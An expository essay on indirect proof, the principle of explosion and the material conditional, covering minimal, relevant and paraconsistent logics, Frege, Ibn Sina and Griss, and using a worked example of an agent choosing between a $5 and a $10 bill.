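# Indirect proof, the principle of explosion, and reasoning about what an agent will do

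## What is an indirect proof, and what does it mean that a contradiction entails anything?

An indirect proof establishes a claim by supposing that it is false and deriving a contradiction. The method is also called *reductio ad absurdum*, Latin for "reduction to absurdity". Nicholas Rescher, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductio ad Absurdum*, traces the name to a Greek phrase in Aristotle's *Prior Analytics*, and Greek mathematicians used such proofs routinely. Everyday argument has a looser version, in which the supposition leads only to something that everyone knows is false. UT Austin's *Reductio ad Absurdum* gives the example that the earth can't be flat, because people would be falling off the edges. Logicians and mathematicians usually require an outright contradiction.

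Philosophers, economists and decision theorists also use indirect proofs to show what a rational agent will do. They suppose that the agent acts otherwise and derive a contradiction. Critics object that these proofs are empty. If the agent cannot act irrationally, they argue, then supposing that it does produces a contradiction, and a contradiction entails every proposition, by a standard principle of logic called explosion. Judging this objection requires knowing exactly what the reasoner supposes and which other claims the reasoner keeps while supposing it.

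### Entailment, supposition and discharge

A proposition is something true or false, such as "it is raining". Its negation, "it is not raining", is true exactly when the proposition is false. Premises entail a conclusion when there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, uses "case" to mean any conceivable scenario, actual or not. Propositions are consistent if they are all true in at least one case, and inconsistent otherwise. The most obvious inconsistency is a contradiction, which consists of a proposition and its negation.

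A supposition is a proposition that someone takes up for the sake of argument, without asserting or believing it. The reasoner works out what follows from it together with a set of accepted claims, called the premise set. The reasoner then discharges the supposition, which means ending the reasoning under it and stating a result that no longer depends on it. In the simplest case, the reasoner supposes A, derives B, and discharges the supposition by concluding "if A then B".

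After discharging a supposition, the reasoner can no longer use it or anything derived under it. The Open Logic Project's *Basic rules for TFL* (truth-functional logic) gives an example. Suppose that Queen Boudica stood twenty feet tall. It trivially follows that she stood twenty feet tall, so we may discharge the supposition and harmlessly conclude that if she stood twenty feet tall, she did. But a reasoner who then combined the discharged supposition with this conditional would have "proved" that Boudica really was twenty feet tall, and could prove anything else the same way.

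### The square root of 2

The standard example of an indirect proof shows that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. The premise set is ordinary arithmetic, and the proof relies mainly on two facts from it: every fraction can be written in lowest terms, with a top and bottom that share no factor greater than 1, and the square of an odd number is always odd.

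1. **Supposition:** √2 is rational.
2. Then √2 = a/b for some whole numbers a and b that share no factor greater than 1.
3. Squaring both sides and multiplying by b² gives a² = 2b².
4. So a² is even. Since odd numbers have odd squares, a is even too.
5. Write a = 2c. Then 4c² = 2b², and so b² = 2c².
6. So b² is even, and by the same reasoning b is even.
7. **Contradiction:** a and b share the factor 2, yet they share no factor greater than 1.
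8. **Discharge:** √2 is not rational.

Steps 2 to 7 all depend on the supposition. There are no such numbers as a and b, and the proof establishes only step 8 as a fact about numbers, not intermediate steps such as "a is even".

In Rescher's general pattern, an indirect proof derives a contradiction from the assumption to be refuted together with facts already established, and then rejects the assumption. The derivation shows only that the whole collection is inconsistent. Rejecting the assumption in particular takes confidence in everything else, and that confidence can be misplaced. Craig DeLancey's textbook chapter *Reductio ad Absurdum* (Milne Publishing) gives a historical example. Galileo supposed that there are actual infinities, among them the collection of all natural numbers and the collection of all squares. Every number pairs off with its own square, so the two collections have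 the same size. But every square is a natural number and many natural numbers are not squares, so the natural numbers must be more numerous. Galileo concluded that there are no actual infinities. Georg Cantor, the founder of set theory, later rejected a different premise, that an infinite collection must be larger than another if it contains everything in the other and more besides. Galileo's derivation was valid, but he rejected the wrong assumption, and mathematicians have mostly sided with Cantor.

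### Two arguments under one name

Two slightly different arguments are called indirect proof. In one, the reasoner supposes P, reaches a contradiction and concludes not-P. In the other, the reasoner supposes not-P and concludes P in the same way. The two look alike, and the mathematician Andrej Bauer complains in *Proof of negation and proof by contradiction* (Mathematics and Computation, 2010) that his colleagues cannot tell them apart. He calls the argument for not-P a proof of negation and keeps "proof by contradiction" for the argument for P.

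The difference matters to intuitionists, logicians who do not grant that every proposition is either true or false. They accept proof of negation but reject proof by contradiction as a general method, because they think deriving a contradiction from not-P establishes only not-not-P, and getting from there to P takes a further principle they do not accept. Their objection is strongest when P is a claim that something exists. An example is the theorem that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 is bounded, meaning that some number exceeds all its values. One can suppose that no such number exists and derive a contradiction, but this does not provide a bound. Bauer reworks the argument into a direct proof that does provide one.

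The proof that √2 is irrational is a proof of negation, since "irrational" means "not rational", and intuitionists accept it. By a theorem on the form of intuitionistic proofs, any proof of a negation can be rearranged so that its last move is the one in step 8, so the method can't be avoided. Most mathematicians call both kinds of argument indirect proofs, which does little harm unless an objection depends on the difference.

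### Explosion

The principle of explosion is that a contradiction entails every proposition. It follows in five lines from rules that hardly anyone would question. Let A be "it is raining" and B be "Queen Boudica stood twenty feet tall".

1. A and not-A. (The contradiction.)
2. A. (From line 1.)
3. A or B. (From line 2.)
4. Not-A. (From line 1.)
5. B. (From lines 3 and 4.)

Line 3 is an odd thing to say, but it is weaker than line 2 and follows from it, because an "or" statement is true if either side is true. Line 5 uses disjunctive syllogism. The Open Logic Project's *Additional rules for TFL* illustrates this rule with Elizabeth, who is either in Massachusetts or in DC, is not in DC, and so is in Massachusetts. Lines 1 and 2 do not involve B, so the same steps would prove any other proposition, including the negation of B.

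William of Soissons found this derivation in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), and it is now named after the twentieth-century logician C. I. Lewis. No one in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became orthodox only when logic became mathematical near the end of the nineteenth century. Some logicians still reject it and have built "paraconsistent" logics without it. Intuitionists mostly keep explosion, although they are cautious about indirect proof.

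The same result follows more directly from the definition of entailment. Premises entail a conclusion if there is no case in which the premises are all true and the conclusion is false. A and not-A are never both true, so there is no case in which they are both true and Boudica is of ordinary height. The entailment therefore holds, because it has no counterexample.

Explosion concerns what follows from a contradiction. It gives nobody a reason to believe that Boudica stood twenty feet tall, because nobody has a true contradiction to start from. In the proof about √2, a reasoner who had reached step 7 could have gone on to derive that she did, or that 7 is even, but only under the supposition that √2 is rational. Discharging that supposition would leave the reasoner with "if √2 is rational, then Boudica stood twenty feet tall", which sounds odd but is true on the usual logical reading of "if".

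### The material conditional

On that reading, "if A then B" means the same as "not A, or B". Logicians call this the material conditional, and a table of the four combinations of true and false for A and B defines it completely.

| A | B | not A | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

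The top two rows are unsurprising, but the bottom two, where A is false, trouble most people at first. *“If…then….” and “It is not the case that…”*, another of DeLancey's chapters from Milne Publishing, defends them with an example about an unknown number. Everyone accepts that if the number is divisible by 4, then it is divisible by 2. But the number might be 6, which makes the first part false and the second true, or 7, which makes both false. If the sentence is true whatever the number is, then an "if…then" sentence has to be true in both of those cases.

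A material conditional "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, even if A and B have no connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* calls this one of the paradoxes of material implication. Denying a material conditional is just as awkward. On this reading, someone who denies "if God exists, all criminals will go to heaven" has asserted that God exists.

Much of the trouble over indirect proofs comes from confusing explosion with the fact that a material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false. If Ann does not have red hair, then "if Ann has red hair, Boudica stood twenty feet tall" is true as a material conditional. But "Ann has red hair" does not *entail* anything about Boudica, since we can conceive of many cases in which Ann has red hair and Boudica is of normal height. The pair "Ann has red hair" and "Ann does not have red hair" does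 entail everything, because it is a contradiction. A reasoner who supposes the first gets that pair only by keeping the second, or something that entails it, among the premises.

### Ann and the two bills

Ann is also useful for thinking about choice. A $5 bill and a $10 bill lie on a table, and she may take one of them. Three premises describe her situation:

- Ann takes either the $5 or the $10, and not both.
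- She knows how much each bill is worth.
- Whenever she knows which of two sums is larger, she takes the larger.

We can prove indirectly that Ann takes the $10. Suppose that she does not. By the first premise, she takes the $5. By the second, she knows that the $10 is the larger sum, so by the third she takes the $10. This contradicts the supposition, so we discharge it and conclude that she takes the $10.

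As written, this is a proof by contradiction in Bauer's narrow sense, but an intuitionist can also prove the result. The intuitionist supposes that Ann takes the $5, derives a contradiction, and concludes by a proof of negation that she does not take it. Since she takes one bill or the other, it follows by disjunctive syllogism that she takes the $10. So any flaw in the proof about Ann is separate from the intuitionist's objection to proof by contradiction.

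### The objection

The critic's case against the proof is that the premises already settle what Ann does, so supposing that she leaves the $10 on the table contradicts them. Anything follows from inconsistent assumptions, including that she takes the $10, that she takes nothing, and that the $5 makes her a millionaire. On this view, deriving a contradiction a few lines later reveals nothing new, because the supposition introduced it. Trying to picture the supposition as true doesn't help either. A woman who takes the $5 does not always take the larger sum, so she is not the Ann of the premises, and nothing about her bears on what Ann will do. We also can't use the supposition to learn what taking the $5 would have brought, because "if Ann takes the $5, she gets $5" and "if Ann takes the $5, she gets a million" are equally true.

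The social theorist Jon Elster raised a version of this objection in 1993 to a standard argument about rational players of a game. In that argument, a player supposes that the game has reached its last round, which rational players never reach. Elster held that we can suppose this only if we take some player to be irrational, and that the argument then fails because it requires rational players. The mathematician Zeilberger (2005), in *Opinion 70*, replied that the same complaint would rule out every proof by contradiction, including the one about √2. That theorem is about pairs of numbers with no common factor, but in its proof we reason about a pair that turns out to have one.

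Zeilberger gives a good reply to part of the objection, but the objection contains three separate claims, and answering one may not answer the others.

One objection is that the proof is trivial, because if everything follows from the supposition, then deriving a contradiction from it shows nothing in particular. The existence of a direct proof makes this objection somewhat more plausible. Ann knows that $10 is more than $5, so she takes the $10, and the supposition looks unnecessary.

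Another complaint is that the supposition is incoherent. This complaint is about the act of supposing, whatever the rules of proof allow. On this view, a person who is certain that Ann takes the larger sum cannot really suppose that she takes the smaller one without tacitly imagining a different person.

The remaining claim is that conditionals about the action Ann does not take are useless. People who choose by comparing their options need to know what each option would lead to, including the ones they will reject. They can't learn this from a conditional that is true whatever follows "then". The comparison with √2 is irrelevant to this claim, because no one uses that proof to find out what would happen if √2 were rational. So one can think the proof about Ann is sound and still worry about an agent that tried to choose using such conditionals.

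### Three things "impossible" may mean

The critic says it is impossible for Ann to take the $5. "Impossible" can mean at least three things here, and what we can infer depends on which one is meant.

It may mean only that the proposition is false, that is, that Ann doesn't take it. A false proposition of this sort is true in other conceivable cases. It entails some things, such as that Ann takes some money, but not most others. On reflection nobody would call it impossible, but in conversation people often say "that's impossible" when they mean "that isn't going to happen".

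It may mean that the proposition is inconsistent with the premises, as in the proof about Ann. There is no case in which the three premises hold and she takes the $5, so the supposition and the premises together entail everything, but the supposition alone does not. Without the premise that she goes for the larger sum, there are cases in which she takes the $5, perhaps out of modesty or for a bet. This is true even though the premise describes what she does every time. The Open Logic Project's chapter on logical notions points out that a sentence can be true at all times and still be contingent, that is, true in some conceivable cases and false in others. For example, even if the universe never held fewer than seven things, it could have. Similarly, even if Ann never takes the smaller sum, it is conceivable that she does.

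Or it may mean that the proposition is impossible, true in no case, whatever one assumes about Ann or anyone else. "It is raining and it is not raining" and "√2 is rational" are both impossible in this sense. One can leave a fact of arithmetic out of a proof, but there is still no case in which the fact is false.

So the supposition in the proof about √2 is impossible in a stronger sense than the supposition in the proof about Ann. If an impossible supposition invalidated an indirect proof, that objection would count more strongly against the proof about √2, whose theorem everyone accepts, than against the argument about Ann's two bills. The comparison changes if we replace Ann with a computer program that reasons about its own code, as in the "five-and-ten problem" of the LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars*. What a fixed program returns on a fixed input is a mathematical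 fact, so the supposition that it returns something else is as impossible as a rational √2.

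## If a false supposition entails everything, why does an indirect proof prove anything?

The charge of triviality is correct that, given the premises about Ann, the supposition that she leaves the $10 on the table entails everything, including that she is a millionaire and that she is a pauper. But an indirect proof needs only one contradiction. If even one consequence cannot be true, then the supposition and the premises cannot all be true, and the proof is complete. The extra consequences are only further reasons to reject the combination. They do no harm afterwards, because the reasoner drops them all when she discharges the supposition.

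The critic also overlooks that we usually find out that a supposition entails everything by deriving a contradiction from it, and some suppositions that people expected to fail never yield one. Jacquette (2008), in *Mathematical Proof and Discovery Reductio ad Absurdum*, recalls how Girolamo Saccheri tried in 1733 to prove Euclid's parallel postulate indirectly. The postulate amounts to the claim that exactly one parallel to a given line passes through any point off that line. Saccheri supposed that there were many parallels, derived a series of strange results, and wrongly concluded that he had reached a contradiction. In the nineteenth century, Nikolai Lobachevsky built a geometry on the same supposition, and it is consistent if Euclid's is.

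Arthur Schopenhauer's milder complaint has more merit. He held that an indirect proof convinces us that a theorem is true without showing us why. In Ann's case, the direct argument shows us why, and it does not use the supposition. Jacquette points out that we can turn any valid argument into an indirect proof by adding the negation of its conclusion, deriving the conclusion as before, and noting the contradiction. The indirect proof about Ann is therefore a direct proof with unnecessary steps, but it is still valid.

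### Refuting a supposition without explosion

Kurt Gödel stated the rule of indirect proof in a course at Notre Dame, published as *Logic Lectures* (2017). If a set of premises Δ together with not-P implies both Q and not-Q, then Δ implies P. Gödel explains that not-P is incompatible with the assumptions Δ. The rule does not depend on what else Δ and not-P imply.

A rule might still depend on explosion without mentioning it. One way to check is to remove explosion from logic and see whether the rule goes too. The Norwegian mathematician Ingebrigt Johansson did this in 1937, after an exchange of letters with the intuitionist Arend Heyting that van der Molen (2016) describes in *The Johansson/Heyting letters and the birth of minimal logic*. Heyting's axioms for intuitionistic logic included two about negation:

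- If not-a, then a implies b.
- If a implies b and a also implies not-b, then not-a.

The upper axiom is explosion in the form of a conditional. Johansson objected that once someone has refuted *a*, this axiom makes *b* follow from *a* "even if this had not been the case before". Andrei Kolmogorov had objected in 1925 that an equivalent axiom concerns the consequences of something impossible and has no intuitive support. Johansson dropped the upper axiom and kept the lower one, which lets us refute a supposition that leads to a contradiction. He called the resulting system minimal logic.

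Johansson also gave a second formulation, which makes it easier to see why the rule still holds. He let f stand for an arbitrary contradiction and defined "not-a" as "if a then f". To refute a, we suppose a, derive f, and discharge the supposition by concluding "if a then f", which is not-a by definition. So refuting a supposition is a case of proving a conditional, and we never infer anything from f.

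The proof about √2 works in minimal logic with one adjustment. Its fourth step goes from "a² is even" to "a is even" by ruling out that a is odd. This uses disjunctive syllogism, which minimal logic lacks, so we consider both cases instead. If a is odd, then a² is both odd and even, which is a contradiction. If a is even, the proof continues, with the same two cases for b, until it reaches the contradiction about common factors. Every case ends in a contradiction, and that is enough to refute the supposition.

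Losing disjunctive syllogism is still a real drawback. Johansson recovered part of it by showing that whenever "a or b" and "not-a" are both theorems of minimal logic, b is a theorem too. But a reasoner can't rely on this when arguing from premises that might be inconsistent.

### Suppositions that do no work

Minimal logic comes close to explosion because it lets us derive the negation of any statement from a contradiction. If our premises include both A and not-A, we can suppose an unrelated statement B, point to the contradiction we already have, and discharge B by concluding not-B. Logicians call this vacuous discharge, because the supposition played no part in producing the contradiction. Standard formulations of reductio allow it. *The Syllogistic with Unity* (2011), for example, explicitly states that a reasoner may apply the rule without discharging any occurrence of the supposition.

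So in minimal logic a contradiction entails the negation of every proposition. Johansson noticed this himself, according to von Plato, in *invention of minimal logic*. Bílková and Colacito (2019), in *Proof Theory for Positive Logic with Weak Negation*, remark that it makes negation meaningless in an inconsistent theory. To get the rest of explosion we need only double negation elimination, the step from not-not-C to C that intuitionists refuse to take:

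1. A. (Premise.)
2. Not-A. (Premise.)
3. **Supposition:** Queen Boudica did not stand twenty feet tall.
4. **Contradiction:** lines 1 and 2.
5. **Discharge:** it is not the case that Boudica did not stand twenty feet tall.
6. Boudica stood twenty feet tall. (From line 5, by double negation elimination.)

According to Wikipedia's *Minimal logic*, adding double negation elimination to minimal logic produces all of classical logic. A mathematician who accepts indirect proof in its full classical form therefore also accepts explosion.

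This does not help the critic much, because good indirect proofs differ from the one about Boudica. The philosopher Mark Colyvan gave a more tempting example in 2008, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* repeats. In early set theory, the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself. Therefore the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that was then unproved, is true. We could make this look like an indirect proof by first supposing that the hypothesis is false, but the contradiction remains if we delete that supposition. If we delete the supposition from the proof about Ann, the contradiction disappears, because her three premises are all true when she takes the $10. Deleting it from the proof about √2 leaves ordinary arithmetic, in which nobody has found a contradiction.

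Relevant logics include this test in their rules. Their founders, Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, wanted the premises of a valid argument to have a real connection with its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* describes the resulting notion of proof as demanding the "real use" of premises. In Anderson and Belnap's system, each supposition gets a number, and each later line carries the numbers of the suppositions it depends on. A reasoner may discharge a supposition only if its number appears on the contradiction. Lines 1 and 2 above do not depend on line 3, so the rules forbid the step to line 5. They allow the proof about Ann because the supposition that she does not take the $10 is one half of the contradiction.

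Enforcing this requirement takes some care, because a reasoner can fake the use of a supposition. From A and B we may infer "A and B", and from that A again, which now appears to depend on B. Anderson and Belnap block this trick by restricting when a reasoner may join two lines with "and". Tennant (2023), in *Core Logic as the Point of Convergence of Different Lines of Investigation*, instead bans all detours that put a sentence together only to take it apart. He also bans vacuous discharge in both forms of indirect proof.

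Explosion may still return. *A Proof in Coq that Core Logic is not Paraconsistent* (2026) objects to Tennant's rule for conditionals, under which someone who has derived an absurdity from A may conclude "if A then B" for any B. This is close to the axiom that Johansson rejected. If A is itself the absurdity, we immediately get "if absurdity, then B", and anyone who has reached an absurdity can derive B in one more step. Tennant replies that the extra step creates a forbidden detour, so the result is not a proof. Because he forbids such detours, he can't always join two proofs end to end and get a third. The dispute is about conditionals and chaining proofs, and both sides let a reasoner refute a supposition that really produces a contradiction.

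Graham Priest's logic of paradox (LP) is more radical. It has three values: true only, false only, and both. Negation swaps the first two and leaves "both" as it is. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true only or both) whenever all its premises are. Reductio fails in LP, as we can work out from the tables in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Let the side premises be p and not-p, and let the supposition be q. Together they entail "p and not-p", so by reductio the side premises should entail not-q. But if p is both and q is true only, each side premise is at least true while not-q is false only, so the side premises do not entail not-q.

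In that proof the contradiction didn't depend on q, but LP also blocks some indirect proofs in which the contradiction does depend on the supposition. For example, the premises "it is Monday" and "it is not both Monday and raining", together with the supposition "it is raining", yield a contradiction that depends on all three. LP still doesn't let us conclude that it isn't raining, because if "it is Monday" were both true and false, the premises could be at least true while "it is raining" was simply true. The problem may lie in the premises rather than the supposition. This can't happen when there are no side premises, and if a supposition by itself entails a contradiction in LP, its negation is always at least true.

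### Which claim has to go?

Even in classical logic, the claim to reject may be a premise rather than the hypothesis, as it was in Galileo's argument about infinity. Jacquette gives an example about two politicians. The premises are that Mark will run for Vice-President, and that he will not run if Susan does not run for President. Suppose that Susan does not run. Then Mark both will and will not run, so we conclude that Susan runs. But someone who doubts either premise can avoid the contradiction by rejecting that premise instead. Logic alone does not determine which of the three claims to reject, even when one is labelled "the hypothesis".

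Sometimes the reasoner does not need to choose which claim to reject. Rescher mentions the trial of Socrates, whose accusers said both that he did not believe in gods and that he believed in beings inspired by gods. Socrates only needed to point out that these charges conflict. His accusers had asserted both, so they had to decide which to withdraw.

Jacquette concludes that indirect proof is an art that requires judgment, unlike more mechanical rules such as inferring Q from P and "if P then Q". This exaggerates the difference. Someone who doesn't want to accept Q can give up P or the conditional instead. Without further judgment, either kind of proof establishes only that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion.

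In Ann's case, the obvious alternative is to keep the supposition and give up the premise that she always takes the larger sum when she knows which it is. A critic who says that a woman who takes the $5 "is not the Ann of the premises" has in effect done this. The remark is true, but it is no objection to the proof, because the critic has conceded what the proof was meant to establish, that the supposition and the premises can't all hold.

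The choice of what to give up is forced when the premises are fixed. Nobody would give up the fact that odd numbers have odd squares to keep the supposition that some fraction equals √2. In a textbook problem about Ann, the premises are instead fixed because they specify whom the problem is about. If the question is what a person who always takes the larger sum will do, replying "perhaps she doesn't always take it" doesn't answer it.

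The choice is open when the premises are beliefs about an actual woman. Suppose we are 95% confident that Ann knows what the bills are worth, and 90% confident that she takes the larger sum whenever she knows which it is. The direct argument needs only these two premises. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most 15%, so we should be at least 85% confident that she takes the $10. Now suppose we watch her pick up the $5 and walk away. We have observed what we only supposed in the indirect proof, so at least one of the two premises is false. She may have misread a bill or been modest. We can't tell which by logic alone, so we would have to ask her. Players in a game face a similar choice when an opponent makes a move that no rational player would make.

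### What if some contradictions are true?

All of this assumes that a contradiction is never true, which dialetheists deny. They hold that some sentences are both true and false, and their main example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then it is not true, and if it is not true, then it is true. Most logicians conclude that something is wrong with the sentence or with our concept of truth, but dialetheists accept the contradiction. If they are right, reaching a contradiction does not by itself refute a supposition, since the contradiction might be true.

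Richard Sylvan, who coined the word "dialetheism" with Priest in 1981, was willing to resist one well-known indirect proof on these grounds. Computer scientists prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They suppose that there is such a program and show that it would have contradictory outputs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sylvan suggested such machines could exist.

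The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialetheism* (1998) sets out several classical replies. One relies on explosion. If a single contradiction were true, everything would be true, and plainly not everything is. This will not persuade dialetheists, who reject explosion for that reason. Another relies on the meaning of "not". If "not-A" is true exactly when A is not true, then A and not-A can't both be true. Dialetheists answer that "not-A" is true exactly when A is *false*, and that it begs the question to assume that no sentence is both true and false.

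Terence Parsons raised a more practical difficulty in 1990. If you assert A and a dialetheist answers "not-A", you can't tell whether the two of you disagree, because the dialetheist may accept both. Priest replies that denying A is a separate act from asserting its negation. That seems a fair answer, but it means dialetheists need grounds for denial other than a contradiction. One such ground is that a claim entails everything. Dialetheists think some contradictions are true, but they agree with everyone else that it is absurd to say every proposition is, so they too would reject a supposition that really did entail everything.

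Dialetheism therefore doesn't support the charge of triviality. If explosion holds, a contradiction can be true only if everything is, so deriving one is a good reason to reject the supposition. If explosion fails, the charge fails because the supposition that Ann leaves the $10 doesn't entail everything. A critic could still suggest that "Ann takes the $10" is both true and false, but most paraconsistent logicians accept classical reasoning wherever there is no inconsistency to worry about, and a choice between two bills involves none of the self-reference that makes the liar sentence hard.

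## Can one coherently suppose what is false or impossible?

A critic may grant that deriving a contradiction refutes a supposition, but doubt that anyone can coherently make the supposition in the first place. If we are certain what Ann will do, this objection applies to supposing that she will do otherwise. It is stronger for √2, because there may be nothing definite to suppose when we suppose that √2 is rational.

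Supposing something takes less than believing it or picturing it. To suppose that Ann takes the $5, a reasoner has to understand the sentence and be willing to work out what follows from it and the premises. The reasoner doesn't have to imagine a scene in which Ann always takes the larger sum and also takes the $5, which is impossible. Still, some very able logicians and mathematicians have thought that reasoning from a falsehood is illegitimate or even impossible.

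### Frege on inferring only from truths

Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, held that a premise must be true and that the reasoner must recognise it as true. He wrote in 1910 that "from false premises nothing at all can be concluded". *Frege on Axioms, Indirect Proof, and Independence Arguments in Geometry* (Tappenden, 2000) quotes this alongside many similar passages. In a letter of 1917, Frege considered someone who arrives at "2 > 2" from "2 > 1" and an arbitrary false conditional. He called this a pseudo-inference because it adds no support for the conclusion.

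According to Frege, nobody can infer anything from a contradiction. This conflicts less than it seems to with explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, if we take entailment as a relation between propositions and inference as an act by which someone comes to know something.

But an indirect proof appears to begin with a falsehood and draw conclusions from it. Frege's answer, in lecture notes of 1914, was to write the supposition into every line as an "if" clause. The proof about √2 then runs roughly as follows:

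1. If √2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a and b are both even.
2. If √2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a and b are not both even.
3. So √2 is not a fraction in lowest terms.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, and the reasoner asserts both. In general, Frege infers P from "if not-P then Q" and "if not-P then not-Q". The false proposition appears only as part of a true one, and Frege claimed that we never entertain it in such a proof, "even as a hypothesis". He described how someone might try to prove Euclid's parallel postulate this way, by keeping its denial as a condition in each line until the "then" part of one contradicted the other axioms.

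Lines 1 and 2 are material conditionals with a false antecedent, so they are bound to be true. This doesn't make the proof circular, because we can check both lines without knowing whether √2 is irrational. Line 1 follows from the fact that odd numbers have odd squares, and line 2 from the meaning of "lowest terms".

Tappenden notes that several nineteenth-century philosophers whose work Frege knew, including Bernard Bolzano and Hermann Lotze, had also criticised indirect proof, and that Bolzano shared Frege's view that inference proceeds from truths to truths.

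### Carrying the supposition along

The Persian philosopher Ibn Sīnā, whom Latin writers called Avicenna, had also reached Frege's solution about nine hundred years earlier. *Ibn Sīnā on reductio ad absurdum* (Hodges 2015) translates and explains his analysis. Ibn Sīnā thought that people who argue by reductio state the supposition once and then leave it out, although they intend it to govern every later line that depends on it. He restored it to each of those lines as an "if" clause.

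This works only if adding the clause never spoils a valid step. That is, whenever A and B together entail C, "if S then A" and B must together entail "if S then C". Ibn Sīnā worked through more than fifty examples of essentially this problem and concluded that such steps are valid. He lacked the tools to prove it in general, but Hodges confirms that he was right. The last step of the argument then goes from "if S then C" and "not-C" to "not-S". This also fit Ibn Sīnā's theory of the mind, in which the part that combines premises cannot accept a proposition and its negation as a pair of inputs.

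The method in today's textbooks dates from 1934, when Stanisław Jaśkowski in Poland and Gerhard Gentzen in Germany independently published systems of "natural deduction". In these systems, a reasoner who has supposed that √2 is rational can write "b is even" without asserting it. A box, indentation or other mark shows that the line depends on the supposition. We can turn such a proof into one of Frege's sort by replacing the mark with the clause "if √2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms" at the start of each dependent line, and the conversion also works in reverse.

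Some scholars have thought that Frege was not entitled to his account of indirect proof, because he had no notion of logical consequence that applied to false propositions. Ivan Welty, in *Frege on Indirect Proof* (2011), replies that Frege did not need one. Welty holds that Frege's account is as workable as the standard modern account, and may be best understood as a restatement of it from a higher-order point of view.

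That seems right, and it considerably weakens the charge of incoherence. If supposing something impossible turned out to be confused, a mathematician could stop doing it and keep the theorems by writing every line of the proof as a conditional, with the old supposition as its antecedent. The proofs would be tedious to write, and she would still have to understand the antecedent. Frege had no trouble with this, because he allowed that a false thought can be useful as the antecedent of a conditional. Anyone who wants to press the charge against his version has to say that "√2 is rational" has no clear content.

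### A mathematics without negation

G. F. C. Griss came close to saying this. He was an intuitionist, and intuitionists regard mathematics as mental construction. Most of them say that to prove not-A is to show how any proof of A would lead to a contradiction. Griss objected that there is then no proof of A to start from. In a 1946 paper that Shores (2019) reproduces with a commentary, he wrote that nobody can have a "clear conception" of a supposition that later proves to be a mistake. In *Sur la négation* (1948), he added that a proof exists only once somebody has given it, so supposing that we have one when none is possible conflicts with the intuitionist's own starting point. He would permit a supposition only if we already know of something that satisfies it.

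This rules out the usual proof about √2, which other intuitionists accept, as well as Frege's version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to the Proof Interpretation*, Griss read "if p then q" as "q follows from p, p is true, so q is also true", and no one can assert that when p is false. Ibn Sīnā had faced a similar problem. In one version of his logic, "whenever p, q" implied that p is true at some time, which, as Hodges observes, causes serious problems for indirect proofs of necessary truths. Ibn Sīnā dropped the implication in a later version.

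Griss thought that we can often manage without negation and even gain by doing so. In one of his examples, a line cuts the sides CA and CB of a triangle at D and E, so that CA : CB = CD : CE. The theorem is that DE is parallel to AB. The usual proof supposes that it isn't. Then a different line through D is the parallel, and it meets CB at some other point F. But the parallel cuts the sides in the same proportion, so CF equals CE, and F and E coincide after all. Griss instead draws the parallel through D, calls the point where it meets CB E′, and shows that CE′ equals CE. So E′ is E, and DE is the parallel. He suspected that diagrams had encouraged the longer proof, because someone who draws the second line will probably draw it in a different place.

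He also replaced the theorem about √2 with the statement that x² − 2 "differs positively from zero" for every rational x. We can prove this without supposing anything impossible. Take any positive fraction a/b. The number 2 divides a² an even number of times and 2b² an odd number of times. So a² and 2b² are different whole numbers, which means they differ by at least 1. Dividing by b², (a/b)² differs from 2 by at least 1/b². For 7/5 the difference is exactly 1/25. This theorem is better than the original because it also gives a minimum distance between 2 and the square of each fraction.

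None of this shows that the original proof was incoherent, and rebuilding the rest of mathematics takes a lot of work. Griss had to define even "different" without using "not", starting with the natural numbers. He could not allow empty classes either, since a class with no members corresponds to a property that nothing has. He was surprised that this met more resistance than his rejection of negation.

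### Replies to Griss

Hans Freudenthal, another intuitionist, had raised a similar objection in 1937. He argued that a merely hypothetical construction gives us no material to work with. Heyting answered with an example about the decimal expansion of π. If the sequence 0123456789 occurs in it, then so does 012345678. In 1937 nobody knew whether the longer sequence occurs, but the conditional was obviously correct, because anyone who found the longer sequence would have found the shorter one too. (It does occur. A computer search in 1997 located it, starting at the 17,387,594,880th digit.)

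The difficulty for Griss is worse when a person can't tell which of two suppositions is impossible. Someone might suppose that √1681 is a fraction and then, separately, that √1682 is. Few people can tell at a glance which of these is impossible. √1681 is 41, while √1682 is 29 times √2 and therefore irrational. Before she does the arithmetic, she seems to be doing the same thing both times. If Griss is right, she clearly conceives only the first supposition, but she can't notice the difference until she has refuted the second. She refutes it by deriving a contradiction from it, which she could hardly do if she had supposed nothing.

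Griss partly answered this by counting posing problems and looking for solutions as "premathematical" activity, where he allowed negation, the principle of excluded middle and even physical experiments. In doing so he conceded most of what a defender of indirect proof needs, which is that people can suppose what is impossible and learn from it. The remaining disagreement is over whether to call the result mathematics.

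Griss had said that nobody knew of a real number that provably cannot equal zero but has not been proved to differ from zero by some definite amount. L. E. J. Brouwer, the founder of intuitionism, published an example in 1948. He used a sequence whose terms are zero for as long as some chosen statement has been neither proved nor refuted. If someone proves or refutes it at stage r, every term from then on is 1/2ʳ. The number that this sequence approaches can't be zero, because then the statement could be neither proved nor refuted, which is a contradiction for an intuitionist. But until someone proves or refutes the statement, nobody can say how far from zero the number is.

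Griss complained that one can't know this number without constantly asking Brouwer how many choices he has made and whether he has found a proof yet (quoted in Franchella 1994, *Brouwer and Griss on intuitionistic negation*). The mathematician David van Dantzig pointed out that Brouwer's argument relies on the notion of absurdity that Griss rejects, so it can't refute Griss without circularity.

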